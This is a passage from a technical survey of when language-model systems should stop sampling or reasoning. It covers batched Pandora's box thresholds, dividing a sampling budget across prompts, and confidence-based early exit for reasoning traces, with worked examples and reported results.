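Dughmi and colleagues model this compromise by adding a setup cost T per batch to Weitzman's Pandora's box problem. The setup cost can represent the time one round takes. Pandora sees all the rewards in a batch together, and the batch size may be limited. In the version that suits language models, the boxes are reusable, so a batch can contain several calls to the same model.

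Each possible batch, such as five calls to a small model and one to a large model, has a reservation value, the score at which the batch's expected improvement equals its total cost. The optimal policy is to repeat the batch with the highest reservation value until a score exceeds that value. If no batch has a positive reservation value, the sampler shouldn't start. The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit and that every call costs something.

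For n uniform scores, the best one exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. Adding up this probability from t to 1 gives the expected improvement, so the reservation value t solves

n/(n + 1) − t + tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) = T + cn.

With c = 0.005 and T = 0.02, the right side is 0.06 for a batch of eight. At t = 0.8564, the left side is 0.8889 − 0.8564 + 0.0275 = 0.06, so the threshold is 0.8564. As with single draws, the threshold equals the net value of the whole search.

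| Batch size | Threshold and net value | Average batches | Average samples | Average score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 0.930 |
| 8 | 0.856 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 0.941 |
| 13 | 0.851 | 1.1 | 14.8 | 0.948 |
| 20 | 0.833 | 1.03 | 20.5 | 0.957 |

A batch size of eight is best, but seven and nine are less than 0.001 worse, so a developer doesn't need the exact optimum. Drawing candidates one at a time is much worse, because the sampler incurs the setup overhead for each one and has to accept a lower score.

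The setup cost also makes stopping rules less valuable. The next table compares the best plan that repeats batches with the best plan that draws only one. The single batch contains 13 candidates whatever the setup cost.

| Setup cost | Best size for a repeated batch | Its net value | Net value of a single batch of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.882 | 0.859 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
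| 0.1 | 12 | 0.765 | 0.764 |

With no setup cost, batches have no advantage, because a sampler could draw the same candidates one by one and stop partway through. When the setup cost is as high as 0.1, ordinary best-of-n is almost as good as the optimal policy.

### Mixing several models in one batch

Trying different values of n is enough to find the best batch when there is only one model, but with several models the best batch may be a mixture. Suppose a batch costs 0.5 to set up and each call costs 0.05. A risky model scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a steady model always scores 0.7. The best batch of only risky calls has three calls and a reservation value of 0.257. One steady call has a reservation value of 0.15. A batch of two risky calls and one steady call has a higher reservation value, 0.275, because the steady answer is available if both risky calls fail.

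Ranking the models by their separate reservation values and batching neighbors in the ranking can miss the best batch. In an example by Dughmi and colleagues, Pandora can open each box only once, a batch holds at most two boxes, and setup costs 10 per batch. Box A costs 1 and contains 100 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Box B costs 1 and always contains 9. Box D costs 91 and always contains 100. Their separate reservation values are 90 for A, 9 for D and 8 for B. Opening A and B together gains 6.1 on average, and every other batch loses on average, but the method never batches A and B together because D ranks between them.

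Dughmi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. With or without reusable boxes, when the size limit is part of the problem or there is no limit, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any policy has a positive expected payoff. An algorithm that always came within a fixed percentage of the best payoff would also determine whether such a policy exists, so no fast algorithm can guarantee that accuracy unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions.

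The proof uses a known hard problem, which is to find, in a list of whole numbers, some whose product is exactly a given target. Each number b becomes a box that fails with probability 1/b, so a batch fails with probability 1 divided by the product of its numbers. Dughmi and colleagues set the costs so that a batch is profitable only when that product equals the target.

Few developers face such finely balanced costs. With three models and at most 20 calls per batch, there are 1,770 possible batches, so a computer can check them all. With 30 models and the same limit, there are about 47 trillion. The hardness result therefore matters mainly for systems that choose among many models, prompts and settings at once.

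For those systems, Dughmi and colleagues give a fast algorithm with a weaker guarantee. If every cost fell by 37%, the batch it finds would be worth at least as much as the best policy at full cost, minus an error that the developer can make arbitrarily small. That batch could still lose money at full cost.

A model at a temperature near zero gives the same answer each time, so it is more like a box that Pandora can open only once. With such models, the best choice of later batches can depend on earlier results. A developer can get at least half the value of the best adaptive policy by fixing the contents of every batch in advance and deciding only when to stop.

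### A threshold that falls when the server is slow

The setup cost is rarely constant on a live server. A batch may take two seconds at night and 20 seconds at a busy time, so a fixed threshold leads to too little sampling when the server is fast and too much when it is slow. Jacobson and colleagues use the time taken by the first batch to predict the time for a second. Their policy allows at most two batches and works as follows:

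1. Draw a first batch of a size chosen in advance. Record the best score and the time the batch took.
2. Estimate the best score's percentile, and predict how long a second batch would take.
3. For each possible size of the second batch, calculate the expected improvement with the formula for uniform scores. Subtract the cost of the samples and the cost of the wait.
4. If the highest result is positive, draw a second batch of that size. Otherwise, stop.

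Suppose each sample costs 0.005, each second of waiting costs 0.004, and a second batch takes as long as the first, whatever its size. Waits of 1.25, 5 and 25 seconds cost 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1, as in the table of setup costs, so the stopping thresholds are 0.882, 0.856 and 0.765. If the best candidate so far is at the 80th percentile, the sampler draws a second batch if the first took five seconds, but stops if it took 25.

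The optimal size of the second batch depends on the first batch's result. With these costs, it is 9 if the best candidate so far is at the 85th percentile and 13 if it is at the 20th. When the number of batches is unlimited, the optimal size never changes.

The percentile scale lets a developer use the same two costs for every prompt and reward model, but the sampler has to estimate percentiles from a few scores. Jacobson and colleagues first fit the upper half of the scores much as Kalayci's group does. With 15 candidates, this fit overestimates the best score's percentile by an average of 1.9 percentage points, so the sampler would stop too often. They correct the estimate with a regression trained on other prompts.

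The regression predicts a distribution for the best candidate's percentile, because using only the average would understate the value of continuing. If the best candidate is equally likely to be at the 80th or the 100th percentile, one more draw improves the score by 0.01 on average. If it is known to be at the 90th, the average improvement is only 0.005.

As in the comparison with BEACON, percentiles don't measure how much the candidates differ. The formula for uniform scores also doesn't apply to pass/fail scores, which can take only two values.

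Jacobson and colleagues tested the policy on stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They simulated waiting times that averaged five seconds before any adjustment for batch size, and converted waiting time into an equivalent number of samples. They then measured how much the policy reduced the combined total of samples and waiting time compared with best-of-40 at the same average percentile.

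| How a batch's time depends on its size | Samples equal in cost to one second | Saving, ignoring the first batch's time | Saving, using it | Saving, using it and true percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

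The large savings in the last two rows occur when the server takes twice as long to generate twice as many candidates, so splitting a batch in two adds no waiting time. Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to be closer to the middle row, where the policy saves 2.6%. Better percentile estimates would help more than timing the first batch, since knowing the true percentiles raises that saving to 11.3%.

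Even these figures come from favorable simulated conditions, in which the standard deviation of the waiting times was twice their mean and the first batch's time predicted the second's exactly. Jacobson and colleagues haven't tested the policy on a live server. They also assume that few other users run such a policy, because the decisions of many such users would affect the server's load. The policy may also give a worse answer to the same question at a busy time of day. They say this matters to a service that aims to treat its users equally.

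### One budget for many prompts

A stopping rule for a single prompt determines whether another sample is worth the compute. A developer with 1,000 prompts and a fixed total of 20,000 samples instead has to choose which prompt gets the next sample. Whether to sample one prompt again therefore depends on how much that sample could help on the others.

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gave an early method for dividing a sampling budget across prompts. Before any sampling, a small model predicts how much each further sample would improve the result on each prompt. The system then assigns samples one by one to the prompt with the largest predicted gain. This greedy procedure is optimal if the predictions are right, because each prompt's gains shrink as its samples increase.

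With a pass/fail check and a chance p that one sample passes, the next sample after b others adds

p(1 − p)ᵇ

to the expected number of solved prompts. Suppose an easy prompt has p = 0.5 and a hard one has p = 0.1. If there are only two samples, both should go to the easy prompt, since its second sample adds 0.25 and the hard prompt's first adds 0.1. If there are 40, the easy prompt should get 8 and the hard one 32, which solves 1.96 prompts on average, compared with 1.88 for an equal split. Damani and colleagues saw the same shift in their tests, where small budgets went mostly to easy and medium prompts and the largest went mostly to hard ones.

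The gain from the last sample in the budget, about 0.004 in the example, is the smallest improvement in quality that justifies drawing another sample. A developer who set this threshold in advance and chose n separately for each prompt would arrive at the same split. A shared budget therefore sets the threshold that single-prompt rules leave to the developer, but the threshold changes whenever the budget or the collection of prompts changes.

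On mathematics problems, the method needed 25% to 50% fewer samples than an equal split to reach the same success rate when the average budget was eight or more samples per prompt. On ordinary chat prompts, it reduced the number of samples by at most 10%. The reduction was 25% to 40% on selected chat prompts whose scores varied either very little or a great deal, which suggests the benefit depends on how much the prompts differ.

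On programming problems with large budgets, the method did worse than an equal split. The model's true success rate was zero on half of these problems, and even a small overestimate on such a problem wastes many samples. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success, the greedy procedure assigns it about 94 samples before assigning an eighth sample to a problem with a 50% chance. Damani and colleagues avoided this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving each problem in a group the same number of samples. That version beat the equal split at every budget they tested.

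A stopping rule would be less vulnerable to this error because it can revise its estimate after each failure. It would also use fewer samples on easy prompts. In the example with 40 samples, a sampler that drew candidates for the easy prompt until one passed, then used the remaining samples on the hard prompt, would solve about 1.98 prompts on average. But it would have to draw candidates one at a time, whereas a system that fixes the allocation in advance can generate them all in parallel.

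### A second round for the prompts that need it

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) uses two rounds, generating the samples within each round in parallel. In the first, every prompt gets the same number of samples. The system smooths each prompt's scores into an estimated distribution and uses it to calculate the gain from further samples. It then divides the remaining budget among the prompts by the greedy procedure and generates the second round. The method needs no separate predictor, so it works with any language model and reward model.

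Their example has two prompts, with a 95% and a 5% chance of success per sample, and 50 samples in total. Splitting the samples equally solves 1.72 prompts on average. If each prompt first gets 10 samples and the other 30 go to whichever prompt has no success yet, the average rises to 1.87. The first round almost always solves the easy prompt, so the hard one usually gets 40 samples instead of 25.

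The gains with reward models were smaller. Raman and colleagues tested groups of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt. They compared the sum of the five best scores under their method with the sum under an equal split, counting a tie as half a win. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the median win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was between 54% and 62%. The method was also competitive with equal splits that used 20% more samples, and its win rate generally rose as the groups grew to 20 prompts.

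The gain was modest partly because the first round used 90 of the 120 samples per prompt. That left the system only a quarter of the budget to move between prompts, and after 90 samples, further sampling improves the results for most prompts very little. Win rates also don't show how much better the answers were.

Adding up scores from different prompts is also difficult because reward-model scores have no common scale across prompts. A gain of two points on one prompt may matter less than a gain of one point on another, but the greedy procedure still sends more samples to prompts whose scores are widely spread. If scores were converted to percentiles within each prompt, all prompts would look alike before sampling, and the second round would go to those whose first-round samples happened to rank lowest.

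With only one prompt, this method can't save anything, because the whole remaining budget goes to that prompt. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the system then generates as many candidates as best-of-n and takes twice as long.

### A separate n for each prompt

A developer can also choose a target chance of success and set the number of samples for each prompt to meet it, without fixing the total. The formula for the satisficing limit gives this number, but the result is reliable only if the estimate of p, the chance that one sample is correct, is accurate. If the target is 99% and p is estimated at 90%, the formula gives two samples. If p is actually 10%, two samples include a correct answer only 19% of the time, and reaching the target takes 44.

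Process reward models score a solution step by step, but their estimates of its chance of success are often far too optimistic. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) calibrate these estimates against how often solutions actually succeeded, so that, for example, about 70% of attempts with an estimate of 70% succeed. They learn a range of plausible success chances for each prompt instead of a single number.

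The rule then picks the smallest n whose chance of success, averaged over that range, reaches the target. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A sampler that used the average p, 50%, would draw seven candidates. Averaging the chances of success instead requires 38, because almost all the risk of failure comes from the possibility that the prompt is hard.

Ma and colleagues tested six language models on two sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of 64 samples per problem. With uncalibrated scores, raising the target hardly changed the number of samples or the accuracy. With calibrated estimates, higher targets led to more samples and generally better accuracy. On the easier set, MATH500, the two strongest models came close to their best accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget.

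On the harder AIME problems, which the calibration data didn't include, calibration roughly halved the average gap between estimated and actual success rates, but large errors remained. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the gap was still 42 percentage points, down from 77. The main comparison is between calibrated and uncalibrated scores in the same formula, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on giving every problem the same n.

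A target for each prompt and a shared budget treat very hard prompts differently. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per sample would need 459 samples to reach the target, so the rule draws the maximum of 64 and the problem probably remains unsolved. If the budget is tight, the greedy procedure gives that prompt no samples and uses them on other prompts. A fixed target makes sense when every user is owed a serious attempt, and a shared budget when only the total number of solved problems matters.

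### Dropping weak candidates before they finish

Parallel sampling can also use less computation if the system abandons some candidates partway through. Jacobson and colleagues describe two such methods. Speculative Rejection (Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores unfinished answers with the reward model and drops those that seem likely to end with low scores. ST-BoN (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the language model's internal states early in each answer and keeps the answer whose states agree most with those of the others.

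If all candidates are equally long and a system drops three quarters of them a quarter of the way through, it generates 56% less text. The user waits about as long as before, since the remaining candidates still have to finish, but doesn't have to wait for a second round. The system may drop an answer that starts badly but would have turned out best. Like voting, ST-BoN can also pick a wrong answer because it is the most typical one.

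These methods reduce the computation per candidate but don't determine how many candidates to start or whether to draw another batch. A developer could combine them with the two-stage policy, but would have to adjust the percentile estimates because the first batch's scores would come only from the candidates that survived.

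## Stopping when each step builds on the last

A system can interrupt a reasoning model at any point before it answers. This is similar to deciding not to draw another candidate, but each reasoning step depends on all the earlier ones, so the gain from another step doesn't come from a fixed distribution. The same is true when a model revises its own draft or a program searches a tree of partial solutions. In all these cases, there is no single reservation value to compare with the current answer.

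### The value of one more step

Here, the value of computation replaces expected improvement. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines it as the expected improvement in the quality of a decision minus a penalty for deliberating. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026) traces the idea through Horvitz (1987), Russell and Wefald (1991) and Hay and colleagues (2012). The statistician I. J. Good (1967) proved that information that carries no penalty can't lower the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision, so only a penalty could make such a reasoner stop.

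Let U(s) be the expected value of the best answer the system could return after the work s, and let c be the cost of a step. If the system has to stop after the next step, which leads to s′, the value of that step is

E[U(s′)] − U(s) − c.

When draws are independent, the net value of one more draw is its expected improvement minus its cost. If the distribution is known, it is optimal to stop when this value reaches zero. When each step builds on the last, the same rule can stop too early.

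Suppose a model's answer is 70% likely to be right, and only one other answer is possible. A right answer is worth 1. Each check subtracts 0.02 and favors the right answer 70% of the time. One check can't improve the result, because the model keeps its answer if the check favors it, and the two answers become equally likely if it doesn't. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore stops without checking, with a value of 0.70. But a system that checks again whenever the first check disagrees, which happens 42% of the time, raises its chance of being right in those cases from 50% to 70%. It makes 1.42 checks on average and has a net value of 0.756.

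Ferguson's condition for looking only one step ahead fails here, because a check that disagrees makes the next check worthwhile. A correct calculation has to include the later steps that a step makes possible, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* points out:

V(s) = the larger of U(s) and E[V(s′)] − c.

For written reasoning, s is the whole text so far, and nobody can calculate V exactly.

In a tree search, the program also has to choose which partial solution to extend. Suppose the first branch is estimated to be worth 0.7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.2. Exploring the second branch gains 0.15 on average, because half the time the program finds that it is worth 1 and switches to it. Learning that the first branch is worth 0.65 or 0.75 gains nothing, since both values are above the second branch's average of 0.6. The search should stop when no further exploration, whether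 one step or several, is worth the computation.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) builds an agent that makes this kind of choice explicitly. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, the agent improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the gain may come from stopping later rather than from choosing better steps.

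### Cutting the reasoning at a fixed length

A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate steps, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. As in MARS, a system can get a provisional answer from a copy of the unfinished trace. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B has to find Allen's age in 10 years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162.

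| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if stopped | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109. The early answer, 99, is Allen's age now. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and spent the second half confirming its answer. A fixed budget of 512 tokens would have been enough for this question, but with 256 the model would have given a wrong answer.

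The s1 project by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing, which can make a trace shorter or longer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When the trace reaches the maximum length, the system inserts the end marker and the words "Final Answer:". If the model tries to finish before the minimum length, the system blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait", which encourages the model to check its work or try another approach.

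Asking in the prompt for a shorter reasoning trace is less reliable than forcing a token budget. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-14B averaged 10,859 tokens with no limit and 11,573 when Yang and colleagues put a limit in the prompt. A forced budget does limit the length, but it sets the same maximum for every question, regardless of how the reasoning is going.

### Stopping when the answer looks settled

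DEER, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses the model's confidence to choose a stopping point for each question:

1. Let the model reason until it writes a word that usually marks a change of approach, such as "Wait".
2. Replace that word with a request for a final answer, and record the probability the model assigns to each token of its trial answer.
3. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities. If it exceeds 0.95, end the reasoning and let the model write its conclusion.
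4. Otherwise, discard the trial answer and let the reasoning continue.

Because the confidence is an average, one doubtful token lowers it less in a longer answer. A four-token answer with one token at 80% and three at 99% has a confidence of 0.94, so the model continues. If the answer has nine tokens at 99% instead of three, its confidence is 0.97, and the model stops despite the doubtful token.

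The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks, followed by average length as a share of the full reasoning length. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops when three answers in a row agree.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.2%, 100% | 82.8%, 100% | 82.6%, 100% |
| No reasoning | 57.8%, 21.6% | 66.9%, 34.1% | 81.8%, 94.4% |
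| Dynasor-CoT | 68.2%, 83.7% | 83.6%, 86.3% | 82.1%, 93.0% |
| DEER | 69.2%, 61.5% | 83.7%, 57.1% | 84.0%, 80.9% |

DEER shortened the reasoning and raised average accuracy with all three models. (QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the end marker, so "no reasoning" saved little.) Accuracy still fell in some cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DEER cut Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 60%, but accuracy dropped from 60.1% to 57.6%. The comparison doesn't include a budget that cuts every trace at the same length, so we can't tell how much the confidence signal adds.

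A model can be confident in a wrong answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that with Qwen3 models, DEER also requires the model to produce the end marker on its own after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a variant that relied on confidence alone was the least accurate of the three versions tested, which included one that used only the marker.

Successive answers can also agree and still be wrong. On the question about Allen's age, a rule that stops after two matching answers would return 99 at 128 tokens. A rule that requires three matches would return the correct answer, 109, but only at 1,024 tokens, when the model has almost finished anyway.

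For tree search, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a similar rule into Dynasor, a system for serving language models. As Jacobson and colleagues describe it, Dynasor tracks a measure of progress called certaindex, which is defined separately for voting, a single chain of thought and two kinds of tree search. It stops when certaindex passes a threshold or the search reaches a fixed limit on computation. Developers choose the threshold by measuring accuracy on validation problems. This is much simpler than estimating the value of exploring each branch, but the threshold isn't derived from the cost of computation, and developers have to retune it for each combination of search algorithm and dataset.

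### Stopping sooner when the server is busy

On a server that handles one request at a time, a long trace also delays everyone in the queue. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, therefore lower the confidence threshold as the number of active requests rises. With their default settings, the threshold is

0.95 − 0.04 × tanh((L − 10)/10),

where L is a smoothed count of active requests. The threshold is 0.95 with 10 requests and 0.92 with 20, and it levels off at 0.91. When the server is idle, a separate limit holds it at 0.97.

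Before the model starts, LASER also sets a maximum number of reasoning steps. With 10 or fewer active requests, the maximum is 6 steps for a 50-token prompt and 15 for a 275-token prompt. With 20 active requests, the maximum is halved and rounded down. Prompt length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a one-line prompt can state an unsolved conjecture.

Tang and colleagues report that LASER cut average response time by 17% to 38% compared with fixed thresholds and lowered accuracy by an average of one percentage point. With one of the two models, accuracy was 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than with a fixed threshold of 0.95.

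The results come from simulated queues, all of which were overloaded. Requests arrived at 0.5 per second or faster, but LASER completed only 0.32 to 0.34 per second and the fixed threshold of 0.95 only 0.28 to 0.31. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform on a server with normal traffic.

The limit on steps probably accounts for most of the time saved. In a test with a burst of traffic, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model took an average of 175 seconds to respond with a fixed threshold of 0.95, 174 with 0.90 and 138 with LASER. LASER's threshold never falls below 0.91, so a lower threshold can't explain its faster responses.

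### A limit on how many right answers are lost

A developer may find it easier to state an acceptable loss than a confidence threshold. Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but answers it incorrectly when stopped early. They keep the share of lost questions below a target, such as 5%, with Learn-then-Test, the kind of calibration test that Quach and colleagues also use. They record the model's provisional answers at checkpoints on questions with known answers, then test stopping rules from most to least cautious until one fails. The system uses the rule that passed and requires the least computation.

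A small calibration set makes the test very strict. At 95% confidence and a target of 5%, a rule may lose at most 6 questions in a calibration set of 250, and at most 1 in a set of 99.

Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets with a learned rule that combines eight features, including confidence, agreement between successive answers and words that suggest backtracking. They trained the rule to predict whether stopping would produce a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right, so stopping counts as safe when full reasoning would also fail. The resampling method of Manvi and colleagues similarly avoids prompts on which another try wouldn't help. The table shows the share of tokens saved at a 5% target.

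| Task and model | Fixed budget | Best of four single signals | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |

Across all 15 combinations of task and model, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The learned rule did better on free-form mathematics with Qwen3, and the fixed budget did better on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The four single signals, which include confidence and agreement, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. These signals are simplified versions of methods such as DEER, so the result doesn't rank the original systems. Savings against full reasoning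 are weak evidence for a stopping rule, because a fixed budget saves nearly as much as the learned rule.

Requesting provisional answers can also cancel the savings from stopping early. On the question about Allen's age, a rule that requests an answer at each of the first six checkpoints and stops at 768 tokens generates 796 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. But some services make the customer resend the unfinished trace with each request, and again to resume reasoning. If resent text costs a quarter as much as generated text, this adds the equivalent of at least 832 generated tokens, so stopping early costs more than full reasoning. A fixed budget of 512 tokens requires only one request and costs the equivalent of about 645 generated tokens, ignoring the prompt.

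The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, the rule lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this in every pair.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a rule for giving up on a problem. The model stops if its confidence is below a minimum that rises as it uses more tokens. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, for example, the minimum could be 4% after 2,000 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 86% after 8,000. Wang and colleagues use calibration questions to limit how often the model gives up on problems it would have solved.

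They tested this with Qwen3-8B on mixtures of problems it could and couldn't solve. When three quarters were solvable, giving up saved few tokens. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached the confidence needed to stop and ran to the full budget. On those mixtures, adding the rule for giving up kept accuracy similar and used fewer tokens. Choosing the schedule is harder when the new traces are much longer than those in the calibration set, because the minimum confidence depends on how many tokens the model has used.

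A stopping rule with a valid guarantee may still save few tokens. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that Learn-then-Test tends to select cautious thresholds when a model's confidence doesn't track its accuracy. Training the model to report confidence that better matches its accuracy reduced the tokens needed for similar accuracy on AMC competition problems. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies Learn-then-Test to a confidence estimator that keeps adjusting itself while the model reasons. The guarantee still holds because the test measures the errors of the whole procedure, including those adjustments.

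### Training a model to choose its own length

Developers can also train a model to stop sooner instead of interrupting it. AdaptThink, which Dong and colleagues include in their comparison, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to skip reasoning on easy questions. Another method, L1, trains a model to follow a stated length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests a version in which each training prompt begins with "Think for N tokens", where N is a random number from 100 to 2,048.

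*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares several of these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first results column is for an easier benchmark, and the second is for Minerva, a set of harder quantitative problems. Each cell shows accuracy, then the average number of tokens.

| Training | Easier benchmark | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
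| None added | 83.2%, 4,882 | 30.1%, 6,210 |
| AdaptThink | 80.4%, 2,563 | 32.3%, 2,912 |
| ThinkPrune-2k | 81.7%, 2,826 | 32.9%, 3,667 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 83.6%, 3,907 | 32.0%, 4,806 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 84.8%, 2,915 | 33.8%, 3,735 |

AdaptThink and ThinkPrune-2k roughly halved the length of the reasoning traces but lowered accuracy on the easier benchmark. SAGE-GRPO, the paper's own method, shortened the traces by 40% and raised accuracy on both benchmarks. The extra training may have improved the model in other ways, so the gains on Minerva don't show that shorter reasoning is better. Standard reinforcement learning left the traces considerably longer than SAGE-GRPO did, yet still raised accuracy by 1.9 points, about half of SAGE-GRPO's gain.

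Training sets the trade-off between accuracy and output length, so a developer who later needs shorter outputs must retrain the model or add a stopping rule, unless the model accepts a length or effort setting.

### Effort settings in deployed models

Some companies let users adjust how much a model reasons. Dong and colleagues note that Qwen3 accepts a thinking budget in tokens. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced low, medium and high effort levels for developers using its o1 model. Anthropic added an adjustable limit on thinking tokens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

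Developers can't tell from any of these settings what makes the model stop before it reaches its limit. A token budget sets only a maximum. A level called "high" doesn't include a number, so developers don't know how much extra accuracy the provider thinks is worth another thousand tokens. They also can't tell from the label whether the same prompt will get less reasoning at a busy time or after an update.

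Most early-exit rules need more access to the model than an effort setting provides. DEER must interrupt the trace and read token probabilities, and Dong and colleagues used open models because their study needed those probabilities. A developer without that access can treat each effort level as a fixed budget and run every level on the same labeled questions. The developer can then count how many fewer questions each level answers correctly than the highest level does, and choose the lowest level where that difference is acceptable.

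### Can longer reasoning make an answer worse?

Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by taking another step that uses no time or compute, because it can always keep its current answer. But a language model's further reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A sampler that stores its candidates can still return the earlier answer, while a chain of reasoning ends with the model's last answer.

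Yang and colleagues found questions that a model answered correctly only when they stopped it early. Stopping corrected the largest number of wrong answers 40% of the way through the reasoning on MATH problems and 50% of the way through on GPQA. In their strongest case, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 23.7% on GPQA Diamond with full reasoning, 29.8% with no reasoning and 31.3% with DEER. Wang and colleagues cite other work from 2025 and 2026 in which shorter completed chains were sometimes more accurate.

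The GPQA result may have another cause. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a model that scores lower after an average of 10,247 tokens may often have failed to give a usable answer. Forcing it to answer would then raise accuracy even if the extra reasoning had done no harm.

Dong and colleagues measured a related effect directly. They let Qwen3-8B complete its reasoning, up to a cap of 8,192 tokens, on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice word problems. The model's own responses were 85.8% accurate. Forcing a final answer after the same traces raised accuracy to 90.0%, a gain of 4.2 points, which is about as large as DEER's average gain with the DeepSeek model. With another model on GSM8K, forcing the answer lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 66.0%.

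Finding a right answer somewhere in a trace is also weaker evidence that stopping early helps than it seems. In a pilot test by Yang and colleagues, about 75% of traces had at least one point where stopping gave the right answer. A system that guessed independently at ten points on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. Answers from one trace aren't independent, so the real effect of chance is smaller, but only testing a rule chosen in advance can show that stopping helps.

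Comparing long and short traces across questions doesn't show whether extra tokens help, either. If a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, but uses 10,000 on each hard one and gets 40% right, its longer traces will look worse even if every extra token helped.

Under Dong and colleagues' 5% target, the learned rule lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 and by 1.6 to 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. They chose the rule to save tokens within an allowed loss, so these figures don't rule out that a more cautious rule would raise accuracy. The studies show that longer reasoning can make some correct answers wrong, but not that stopping early usually makes a model more accurate. Much of the apparent gain from stopping early could come from forcing the model to answer.

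### Using good answers to guide later ones

Later samples can also build on complete earlier answers. Best-of-n ignores what it has already found until the final choice. In sequential reward filtering, which Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, developed, high-scoring answers become part of the prompt for later ones:

1. Draw an answer and score it with a reward model.
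2. If the score reaches a threshold, add the answer to the prompt. Keep only the three most recent accepted answers.
3. Ask the model to point out possible errors in those answers and solve the problem again from scratch.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the answer with the highest score.

Yu and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different styles. Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same mixture, whereas including an accepted answer in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue in the style that produced it. This helps if that style is also more likely to solve the problem.

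For example, suppose the model uses a good style 10% of the time and an ordinary style otherwise. The good style solves the problem in 10% of attempts and produces a near miss in 50%. For the ordinary style, the figures are 0.1% and 5%. A fresh attempt succeeds 1.1% of the time. With one near miss in the prompt, the chance of success rises to 5.3%, and with two, to 9.2%. A sampler that adds near misses to the prompt needs about 20 draws on average to solve the problem, compared with 92 for independent draws.

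If a success is worth 1 and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, an independent sampler should never start. The sampler that uses near misses has an expected net value of about 0.60, although its first draw has an expected gain of only 0.011. A stopping rule based only on the next draw's expected gain would reject that first draw, because a near miss is valuable mainly for improving later draws.

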